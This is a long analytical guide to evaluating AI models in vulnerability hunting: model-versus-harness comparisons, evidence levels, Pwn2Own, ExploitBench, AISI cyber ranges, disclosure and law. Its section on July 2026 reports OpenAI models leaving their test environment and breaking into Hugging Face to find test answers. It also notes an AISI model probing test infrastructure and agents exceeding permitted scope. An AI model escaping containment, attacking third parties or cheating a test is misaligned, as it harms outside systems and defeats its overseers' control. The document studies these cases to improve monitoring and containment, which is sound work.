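The weakest model in the best harness and the strongest model in the worst harness each solved only three of the 17 challenges. The first result supports the claim that the model sets a ceiling, but the second shows that the harness can set one just as low, so these results give no reason to call the model more important. With so few challenges, a difference of one or two between neighbouring cells means little.

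The two better harnesses let the model install tools and type commands directly. The other two restricted it to a fixed set of tools, some of which didn't support ongoing interaction with another program.

A test by a company that sells code-scanning software separates the two effects in another way. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes asking five models to find two flaws that Anthropic had credited to Claude Mythos, one in the operating system OpenBSD and the other in FreeBSD. Each model had eight attempts with a whole file of code, and eight more with only the function (a short, self-contained block of code) that contained the flaw. The table shows how often three of the models made the right flaw their main finding and explained much of how it worked:

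| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

GC3 could cite Opus 4.6, which failed completely until someone narrowed the task, then succeeded completely. Tang and colleagues could cite Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never met this standard, although it did recognise the general nature of the flaw when given only the FreeBSD function. They could also cite Mythos, which had found both flaws without being shown the right function. According to Semgrep, models can find the flaws reliably if someone first describes how they work, as another company, AISLE, had done. In that case, the model is only confirming what a person has already discovered.

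In a real search, nobody knows which function to show the model. A harness could go through every function in turn, but then the number of false alarms becomes crucial, and Semgrep did not report how often the models would see a flaw in a function that had none. Semgrep recommends using conventional scanning, which it sells, to choose the code that a model should examine. That may still be good advice, and GC3 described a team that did much the same.

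In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same harness, with identical tools and instructions, and asked them to work out what two compiled programs did. They compared the answers with those of people who had analysed the same programs in an earlier study. Scores were out of seven, and GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 came within a point of the top human group on both programs. The other six models were less consistent. Because all nine used the same harness, the differences between their results must come mostly from the models.

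The researchers then made the code easier to read. The open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, improved substantially, while the leading closed models showed no significant change. In the campus results, by contrast, a better harness helped the strong models most. Help probably makes the biggest difference to a model that can almost do the task, which would explain both results. The strongest models already had most of the seven points, so they had little room to improve, whereas Haiku 3.5 was so far from solving most of the campus challenges that better tools weren't enough.

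This also helps reconcile GC3 with Tang and colleagues, whose campus study compared models of very different strength. GC3's teams were probably choosing among recent leading models, and when every team has a strong model, most of the difference between teams will come from how they use it. GC3's claim is therefore sensible advice for a department deciding where to spend its effort, but it is not reassurance about the next model, which could raise every team's results at once, including an attacker's.

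An organiser can measure the effects of the model and the harness with only four set-ups, by running each of two models in each of two harnesses on the same tasks. Repeating each set-up several times would show whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. If the weaker model sometimes solves the tasks and the stronger one sometimes fails them, scores can rise or fall with a change of either model or harness.

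## Telling a reported flaw from a working attack

Comparing models, harnesses and people is only useful if the organiser knows what each point was awarded for. One team may report 20 possible flaws in a day while another spends the same day breaking into a single test network. The break-in is a working attack, but someone still has to check each of the 20 reports.

### Five levels of evidence

In the earlier example of the office building with the bad latch, a passer-by who mentions that the side door doesn't seem to close properly has reported a candidate flaw. If the caretaker tries the door and agrees, the flaw is confirmed. It is reachable if the door opens onto the street rather than a locked courtyard. Someone who pushes the door open and walks in has a working exploit. Getting through the inner doors and emptying the safe is the equivalent of compromising a network.

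| Level | Proof it needs | Where an organiser can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | None beyond the report itself | The raw output of any search |
| Confirmed flaw | Someone else reproduces the fault, or the maintainers agree that it is one | A hackathon with careful triage, or a contest such as AIxCC that reruns every proof |
| Reachable flaw | Someone with only an outsider's access gets to the flaw in the software as people run it | A test on a running copy of the service |
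| Working exploit | The attack gives access, data or control while the product's normal defences are on | Pwn2Own and similar contests |
| Compromised network | The attacker gets through several systems to a stated goal | A cyber range, or an authorised attack by a red team |

A CTF flag also proves a working exploit, but against a program deliberately built with flaws. GC3's 407 findings count as candidates, because GC3 did not publish how many it confirmed.

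Evidence at a higher level usually settles the lower levels for the same flaw. If an attacker has used a flaw to break into a system, the flaw is real. But evidence that a flaw exists doesn't show that it can be exploited, and there is no standard rate for estimating how many candidate flaws will lead to working exploits. Attackers can also compromise a network without any new software flaw, for example with a stolen password.

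### From 446 findings to 121

Triage turns candidates into a list of distinct flaws. A comparison that Echo published in November 2026 gives an idea of how many candidates triage removes. Echo is a vendor in software supply chain security, which concerns the outside code that companies build into their products. Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 search the same versions of three widely used open-source projects, with the same harness and the same checks afterwards.

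The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, behaviour the projects had documented and flaws an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 distinct potential issues. One of these appeared in all three models' findings, 20 appeared in two models' findings, and the other 100 appeared in only one model's.

The fall from 446 reports to 121 issues combines four reasons for removing a report, so it is not a false-positive rate. Some of the removed reports correctly described a flaw that was already on the list. Counting each surviving issue once for each model that reported it gives 143 correct reports (100 + 2 × 20 + 3). The other 303 were repeats by the same model or reports that failed a check. An organiser who records why each report was removed can count repeats and failed checks separately, which matters because a repeat takes a minute to dismiss and a plausible false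 alarm can take an afternoon.

Organisers should also decide before the event what counts as a repeat report. A sensible rule is that two reports describe the same flaw if a single repair resolves both. Without a rule, a team can raise its count by reporting every route to the same flaw.

Of the 121 issues, the models had rated 55 "high" or "critical", and Echo sent these for automated testing to see whether each one worked as an attack. The tests confirmed 31 as high severity. The other 66 had passed Echo's earlier checks but did not get this test, so the 121 include both candidates and confirmed flaws.

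The search itself cost about $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Mythos. Mythos produced the most findings that survived, but GLM-5.3 found valid issues that the other two missed. GLM-5.3 was also the worst of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit, so a commissioner will spend some of the savings from using a cheaper model on triage. Echo's co-founder concluded that organisations still have to validate the flaws they find and keep delivering fixes. That conclusion suits a vendor's interests, but GC3 and AISI, which had nothing to sell, reached much the same view about triage.

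### Low overlap and the flaws that remain

When several searchers find mostly different flaws, there are probably many more that none of them found. Earlier, the overlap between two teams gave a rough estimate of how many, and a similar calculation is possible with three models.

The overlap between the three models' findings gives an estimate of how many flaws they all missed, if each model has the same chance, p, of finding any given flaw and they search independently. The number of flaws that exactly two models find, divided by the number that exactly one finds, should be about p ÷ (1 − p). Echo's figures were 20 and 100, so p is about one in six. All three models would miss (5/6)³ of the flaws, or about 58%. The 121 issues they found are the other 42%, so the total is about 288, of which they missed about 167. On the same assumptions, the number of flaws found by all three models should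 be about 1.3, and it was one.

The good fit does not protect the estimate against false positives. Code can be misread in many ways, so two models will seldom invent the same flaw, and most false alarms that survive triage will appear on only one model's list. These false alarms make the overlap look smaller than it is. The estimated number of flaws still to find is the square of the number found by one model, divided by three times the number found by two. If half of Echo's 100 single-model issues were false, the estimate would fall from 167 to about 42. The overlap among proven flaws is therefore a much better basis for an estimate than the overlap among candidates.

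Models' findings may also overlap little because each model misses most of the flaws, even if most of its reports are correct. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, also from a vendor, gives results for one class of flaw, in which a service lets a user open records that belong to someone else. Mythos found 13.9% of these flaws, and 80% of its reports were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 found 14.3%, and 68% of its reports were correct. If two models with those scores searched independently, both would find only about 8% of the flaws that either found.

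Models may also specialise. If each finds a different kind of flaw, their lists won't overlap, even if together they find every flaw, and the calculation would greatly overestimate how many remain. If they all find the same easy flaws, the estimate will be too low, as it is with two teams.

An organiser can separate some of these explanations by running the same model twice. If the findings from two runs of one model overlap as little as those from two different models, the cause is mostly chance, and more runs of the cheapest model may do as well as buying access to another. Echo's researcher concluded that a defender using one model might never see the flaw that an attacker finds with another. If chance is the main cause, this risk would also apply when the attacker and defender use the same model.

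### Can an outsider reach it?

A confirmed flaw may still be useless to an attacker. Models often misjudge whether an attacker can use a flaw, because that depends on how people install the software and who has access to what, and little of that appears in the source code.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports on 27 of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source software, all listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but maintainers and independent scorers agreed about only one. They changed 14 of the 27 ratings, lowering 13.

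Two of the supposedly critical flaws were real, but an attacker would already need a powerful credential to exploit them. One was in Temporal, a system that coordinates long-running jobs. Its maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because the credential required was a privileged internal one. The other was in the storage system MinIO, where an attacker with the credential could only read data.

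In Echo's study, the three models gave conflicting assessments of an issue in a package with more than 350 million downloads a month. One rated it critical, another high, and the third classified it as documented behaviour rather than a flaw. After testing, Echo rated it low.

The best way to prove that a flaw is reachable is to test it on a running copy of the service, starting with only the access a real outsider would have. Where that isn't possible, organisers can at least require each team to state in writing whether its attack starts from the position of a stranger on the internet, someone with an ordinary account, or an administrator. A reviewer can check that statement much faster than a severity rating, and doing so will expose many of the weaker claims.

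But discarding every minor flaw would be a mistake. The research group Epoch AI notes that the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos Preview could combine low-severity flaws into a serious exploit. AISI's five-step route through its own research platform was similar. A commissioner can keep minor findings on a separate list and have a model or a person look for combinations, without asking engineers to fix each one that week.

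### How Pwn2Own proves an exploit

The Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty programme owned by the security company Trend Micro, runs the Pwn2Own contest, choosing the products and setting a prize for each. Contestants register their attacks in advance, and the organisers draw lots for the order, as they did for the more than 60 entries in Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026). After the live attack, each contestant explains the flaw to the organisers in private and hands over the written account required for every exploit.

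The organisers need the private session because a successful attack may rely on a flaw that someone already knew about, which they call a collision. The maintainers may have known of the flaw and not fixed it, or an earlier contestant may have used it. If two teams bring the same one, the draw decides which team gets credit for a new flaw.

The Berlin contest in May 2026 ended with 47 unique zero-days and $1,298,250 in prizes (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). One team, DEVCORE, won $505,000 of that. The Irish contest in October produced 98 zero-days and $1,262,000 in prizes (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*).

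The two contests had different targets, so they don't show that AI doubled the rate of discovery in five months. Berlin's largest prizes were for operating systems, browsers and the software that runs virtual machines, while Ireland's targets included phones, printers and smart-home devices. A fairer comparison is with the first Irish contest, in 2024, which produced over 70 discoveries. The increase since then is at most about 40%, and the list of products has changed too.

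The number of zero-days is also larger than the number of working attacks, because one attack can combine several flaws. *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026) describes one team using five flaws to break into a database and seven to take over a controller for smart lights. Those two attacks made up 12 of the 32 zero-days on the first day in Ireland, when there were 21 entries. The number of successful entries is therefore a better measure of how many products were broken into. More zero-days in a product also don't necessarily mean it is less secure, since a product that takes seven flaws to break may be better defended than one that takes a single flaw.

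Other factors also keep the total down. The Berlin organisers received a record number of submissions and had to turn some away, and more teams than expected withdrew. Teams that attacked Megatron Bridge, an Nvidia tool that converts AI models between formats, reported finding many exploits, though they needed only one to win. The count of zero-days at such a contest is therefore a minimum, and it depends partly on how many entries the schedule allows.

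### What contestants did with AI, and how often they collided

Pwn2Own doesn't divide entrants into those with AI and those without, so the evidence about AI use comes from conversations. In Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), an employee who took part in the private sessions for some of the AI products reports that everyone he asked had used a language model in some way. Nearly all had used one for the written account, which especially helped teams that don't work in English. Many had used a coding agent to look for flaws, and everyone reported a high rate of false positives at that stage. Some had used models mainly to develop the exploit once they had a flaw.

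Nobody in those sessions reported using Mythos. The article's summary goes further than the evidence when it extends these answers to "every team" at the contest, because people who attack AI products may be keener on AI than people who attack browsers. Contestants might also not want to reveal a good method to an organiser whose next contest they hope to win.

The employee concluded that the advantage was speed, not accuracy. This makes sense for an exploit contest, where a team needs only one working attack. It can tolerate 50 false alarms because it will find out which report is real when it tries to build the exploit. GC3's departments had no such test and had to examine each report. A high false-positive rate therefore hinders an attacker less than it hinders a defender, and an evaluator who penalizes a model heavily for false alarms may underestimate the danger.

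Three of the 11 attempts against the AI coding tools on the target list were collisions. Five teams attacked OpenAI's Codex; one failed and one had a collision. Four attacked Claude Code, and two of them collided with earlier entries. Two attacked Cursor, and both succeeded with new flaws. The employee described many of the other flaws in Codex and Claude Code as similar to one another.

Echo's models hardly ever agreed, but they reported everything they could find, including many minor problems. Each of these teams needed only one attack and would naturally choose the easiest one that worked, which helps explain why they agreed. The coding tools also share underlying components, which leads people towards the same weak points.

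Duplicate reports are valuable evidence about attackers, though they make prizes harder to award and organisers usually treat them as a nuisance. If two teams independently bring the same working exploit, a third group elsewhere may well have it too, so the maintainers should fix that flaw first. Organisers should record how many teams found each flaw before merging the reports.

### Levels within an exploit

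Pwn2Own judges entries only by whether they work, so a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures partial progress using 16 results, grouped in five tiers, and a program checks each one. It tested nine models on 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model received the flawed code and the official fix, and had up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Chrome's usual defences for the engine stayed on.

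The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of three attempts. All nine models had the same simple harness.

| Model | Ran the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the engine's protected area | Gained control outside it | Ran code of its own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
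| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A contest that scored only the second column, as AIxCC in effect did, would have scored GPT-5.5 about three quarters as high as Mythos Preview. In the last column, Mythos Preview scored 18 and GPT-5.5 scored zero, a gap that nobody could have predicted from the crashes alone. GPT-5.5 did complete one exploit with OpenAI's own coding tool as its harness.

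The intermediate columns are useful for forecasting too. In May 2026, four of the public models gained some control inside the protected area on at least ten flaws but almost never got out of it. A pass-or-fail test would have given them the same zero as Haiku 4.5, which got stuck much earlier. An organiser who saw the intermediate results would have known which models to test again in a few months.

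Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 each on average. It made three attempts at each of 41 flaws, so each flaw it fully exploited cost roughly $1,400, counting the failed attempts. An exploit in the top tier is also not quite a usable attack. Lee and Brumley did not test whether it would work on a slightly different version of the software or get past security monitoring.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. The same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on noze's company blog. The model may have learned from published explanations of the older flaws during training, or the newer flaws may be harder. Either way, 39% is the better guide to how it would do with a flaw made public last week. In both versions someone else had already found the flaws, whereas Pwn2Own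 contestants have to find their own before they can exploit them.

### Compromising a whole network

A cyber range tests what an attacker can do after the first exploit. The attacker has to move from one machine to the next, collect passwords or other credentials, and reach a goal the organisers set.

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* says the first version of the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten. With so few attempts, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, and did so in three of ten attempts.

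The designers of both those networks had planted a route for an attacker to find. AISI then spent five months building a network called Zero Energy without planting one. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design. The models began on a computer that could send traffic to the network but had no account on it. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research zone without being told how.

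AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still achieve them about one time in 20.

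The fastest run took the five hours reported in that headline and cost about $50. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168, and for GPT-6 Astra it was 42.6 hours and $429. The median is the better figure for estimating how long defenders would normally have, though an attacker who can start many runs at once may care about the fastest.

The conditions matter a great deal here. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets them out:

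- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so the result concerns what the models can do and not what a member of the public could get them to do.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for alerts or responding to them.
- An error in the set-up of a router let the models reach protected internal services directly. They should have had to break into the outer machines first.
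- A Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials was off, because it did not work properly in the simulation.
- The software lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards.

All of these except perhaps the last made the task easier than attacking an equally well-designed real network. The router error let the models skip the first stage of an attack, which affects what AISI can conclude about that stage. What they did afterwards still counts as evidence, because they had to find their own way through a hardened network from a position that many real attackers reach by stealing one employee's password.

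The range was in some ways harder to attack than a typical company, because it had no staff to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that large organisations accumulate. AISI also notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the results. But the range was small and had none of the cloud services most companies now depend on, so success there doesn't translate directly into success elsewhere.

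The absence of defenders is probably the most important condition. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes tests in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sent human red teams against two organisations. They got into both, but the water facility quickly noticed and cut them off, while the government organisation failed to act on its alerts. The attackers' results therefore depended heavily on whether anybody responded. A 15-hour run gives an attentive defender a lot of time to respond, but an organisation that ignores its alerts is not much better off than Zero Energy.

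AISI said that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets that threshold if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second ability, but it has less bearing on the first because it is a single simulated network.

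A hackathon organiser can use a smaller version of this design. It needs a copy of a real network, a goal that a computer can check, and a written record of the attacker's starting access. Having a few defenders respond as they normally would in half of the runs would measure the effect of active defence, which AISI's test left out.

### Reading a headline count: 23,019 vulnerabilities

Anthropic's search of open-source software with Mythos Preview produced one of the largest totals anyone has published. Help Net Security gives the figures as they stood on 22 May 2026:

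| Stage | Number | Highest level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 23,019 | Candidate |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | Candidate |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | Confirmed flaw |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | Confirmed flaw, for those judged real |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | Confirmed flaw, if they agreed and did not just reply |
| Published as a security advisory | 88 | Confirmed flaw |

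The firms judged 90.8% of the 1,900 candidates they checked to be real, but that rate may not hold for the other 21,119. The 1,900 were probably not a random sample, because whoever chose them had good reason to start with the most convincing. The whole list would contain about 20,900 real flaws if the rate held throughout, but about 8,100 if only 30% of the unchecked candidates were real. Checking a random sample of 200 unchecked candidates would narrow this range considerably, and would take about a tenth of the work the firms had already done.

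The small number of advisories isn't evidence that the rest were false, because maintainers need time to write and test a repair, and only 97 fixes had reached the projects by then. Anthropic had also confirmed further flaws that it hadn't yet reported because it and its partners had too few people to handle them. The number of projects is uncertain too. Help Net Security gives 281 and SecurityWeek gives 1,000, so the rate per project could be 82 or 23.

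None of these numbers measures how many of the flaws an outsider could reach. Maintainers lowered some of the ratings, which suggests that the share is well below the model's estimate.

They also don't show how many flaws Mythos could exploit. In a separate test published by Anthropic, Mythos Preview turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits in 181 of 250 trials, or 72.4%. Multiplying 23,019 by that rate would not give a valid estimate, because the trials covered 50 flaws in one program, each trial started from a crash that someone had already found, and Anthropic had removed the browser's outer layers of defence.

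As of May, outside reviewers had confirmed 1,726 flaws, and 21,119 candidates were still waiting for review.

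## Setting limits, containing the models and disclosing the flaws

Every candidate on a list like Anthropic's involves software that somebody owns, runs or maintains, so before anyone finds a flaw, an organiser should settle who has agreed to the search, where the models will run and who will be told the results.

### Permission and scope

The British departments searched their own code and the AIxCC systems attacked altered copies, so permission was simple. It is harder to get for a running service, because a government website may depend on a hosting company and other suppliers whose systems the department can't authorise anyone to attack.

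A written scope should state which systems people may test, which methods they may use and who can stop the test. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's (GC3) rules for outsiders who look for flaws in government systems are a useful starting point. Its *Vulnerability Reporting Service* prohibits changing data, taking more data than needed, disrupting services, running aggressive scans and deceiving staff. Researchers must delete any data they retrieved as soon as they no longer need it, and no later than a month after the flaw is fixed.

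Written rules are not enough to keep agents within the permitted scope. In the trial with experienced testers, most of those who had a model went outside it. An organiser can prevent much of this by letting the agent's computer connect only to permitted systems.

### Legal protection for researchers

GC3's rules don't permit anyone to break the law. If a third party takes legal action against a researcher who followed the rules, GC3 offers only to make it known that the researcher complied. In Britain the main legal risk comes from the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime even if the person meant well.

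In December 2025, the security minister promised a statutory defence, a protection written into law that a researcher could rely on in court. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described the proposed limits in May 2026, based on people whom officials had briefed:

- The defence would cover only the scanning of systems connected to the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability.
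- They would have to do the testing themselves and could not direct others to do it.
- They would have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people have it, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 in the sector.

Researchers who had to stop at once would have only candidate flaws that they couldn't confirm. Under its own rules, GC3 asks for steps that reproduce the flaw and excludes reports of flaws that nobody can exploit. A researcher who kept within the proposed defence could therefore hardly write a report that GC3 would accept. The proposal also didn't address AI agents, so it is unclear whether someone who runs one counts as doing the testing personally.

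The government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Its critics reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objects that tying protection to a qualification would "criminalise the individual, not the act." A defence based on conduct, such as taking no data and reporting flaws privately, would address her objection and some of the government's worry.

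The details may change. On 9 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) again promised a legal defence, this time to let security companies test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution. KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) notes that the government had not yet published the bill or said who would qualify.

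A hackathon on an organisation's own systems shouldn't need this defence, because the owner has authorised the access. The law matters more when participants choose their own targets. The safest option is to limit them to services whose owners have agreed and software that participants can install on their own computers.

### Sending code to a model company

GC3 began with public code because departments could send it to model companies with little further review. But the results of a search can be more sensitive than the code, because a list of unfixed flaws would save an attacker a lot of work. An organiser should find out how long the model company keeps conversations, which of its staff can read them and whether it trains models on them.

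When the code is closed, the input is also sensitive and may include passwords or details of other systems. An organisation that can't accept a provider's terms can run an open-weight model on its own computers, though the model will be somewhat less capable.

### Access to the strongest models

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and the company blocked access for everyone to be sure of complying. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable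 5, clearing the model’s return*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The freeze lasted between two and three weeks. If GC3's month of hackathons had relied on these models at that time, it would have lost them for at least half the series. An organiser should have a second model ready and run it on some of the same tasks beforehand, so that results from different weeks can still be compared after a forced switch.

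Restrictions also affect who can measure a model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, pointed out that independent researchers were not among the vetted users that June. It also reported that the US government had told its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing findings. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Britain's AISI continued to publish, so outsiders had to rely largely on AISI and the models' developers to learn what the strongest models could do.

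In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that even after the controls were lifted, OpenAI and Anthropic still limited access to these abilities through their own vetting programmes and restrictions on the public versions of their models. Epoch AI thinks these limits are probably why the models had so far done more good than harm to security, and cites a large increase in the number of serious flaws disclosed and patched. That increase is good evidence of defensive use, but it doesn't measure how much attackers were using the models, because they don't publish the flaws they find.

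An event that uses the public version of a model measures the model and its restrictions together. A refusal counts as a failure, although an attacker with an unrestricted copy might succeed at the same task. Organisers should count refusals separately from failed attempts.

Open-weight models are available to everyone, but they were behind the strongest models in hacking ability. Epoch AI cites estimates that GLM 5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had come out four to seven months earlier. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were well ahead of both Opus models.

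### The incident at OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. They were trying to cheat by finding the test's answers.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing where it had come from. OpenAI, which was running the test, received an alert from its monitoring on 19 July. Its investigators connected the two events the next day, four days after the announcement, and learned that OpenAI's models were responsible.

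In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, concluded that the company should have protected its internal tests better. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI says that the version it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That version may have had an advantage, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. OpenAI also concluded that it should have responded faster to some early signs, the first of which staff had seen in late May.

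Evaluators have a good reason to turn refusals off, since a test can't measure what a model could do if the model refuses to attack. Monitoring and a secure boundary don't lower a score earned without cheating, so evaluators have no similar reason to remove them. The choice is harder for ordinary product settings. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test, but it didn't report how this affected the score.

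The choice of tasks also contributed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Organisers need some tasks that most systems fail, but where possible they should check that each one has a solution, and they should give credit to an agent that stops and explains why. Epoch AI mentions a similar case at AISI, in which a model accidentally given an impossible task set off an alarm by trying to get into the testing infrastructure.

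OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or in a test. It is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A hackathon could adopt the same rule if someone with the authority to stop the agents is on duty whenever the agents run, including overnight.

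Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that the researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. METR also wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies.

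Epoch AI argues that earlier tests had already shown the strongest models could carry out an attack like this. An organiser who picks a model because it can take over a simulated company should assume that it might also be able to attack the simulation's host. Zhang and colleagues describe how AIxCC put each system on an isolated network in 2025, but the same isolation might not contain a model from late 2026.

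An agent that can only read code and write reports, as in a code review, has far fewer ways to cause trouble than one that runs programs and attacks a network. A commissioner who doesn't have the staff to monitor the agents should therefore choose a code review.

### From private report to repair

A test may uncover new flaws even if it wasn't designed to look for them. After the July incident, OpenAI had to report several such flaws to a software vendor. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes it.

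AIxCC needed a way to do this for the real flaws that its systems found. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which chose Ada Logics to check them. The process described by Woeste, who works at OSTIF, had four main steps:

1. Ada Logics received the list of possible flaws and tried to reproduce each one.
2. The engineers discussed the results with the teams and the organisers, and decided what to disclose.
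3. They reported the verified flaws securely to the maintainers, in several cases with a patch that one of the systems had written.
4. The organisers asked the projects what it had been like to be a target and to receive the reports.

The best feature of this arrangement is that engineers reproduced every flaw before reporting it, so maintainers didn't have to check whether it was real. But some projects had fixed flaws before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks they probably found the same bugs through the entry points for testing that the teams had already sent them. The early fixes helped users, but engineers spent time on flaws that no longer existed. An organiser can avoid this by sending everything to maintainers through one channel.

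When a researcher reports a flaw in a government system, GC3 promises to reply within five working days and aims to triage the report within ten. It tells the researcher when the flaw has been repaired, may ask them to check the repair, and then coordinates publication with them. Its rules set no deadline for the repair, so the researcher could wait a long time.

### The load on maintainers

AIxCC could take this care because it had only a few dozen flaws to disclose. Many open-source maintainers now receive far more reports and have nobody to check them first. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, warned in April 2026 that AI had drastically increased the number of low-quality reports, each of which may take hours or days to assess (*The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery*, 2026).

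The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that the reports and enquiries it received had risen from about nine a month to about 70. If each took four hours, the work would have grown from 36 hours a month to 280, nearly two full-time jobs. A contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on a security mailing list, recalled that the curl project had ended its bug bounty because of worthless AI-written reports.

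Accurate reports can also burden maintainers. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. When many people are searching, they can produce many duplicates even if different models' results hardly overlap, as Echo found with three models. If each of 100 people has a one in six chance of finding a particular flaw, maintainers can expect about 17 reports of it.

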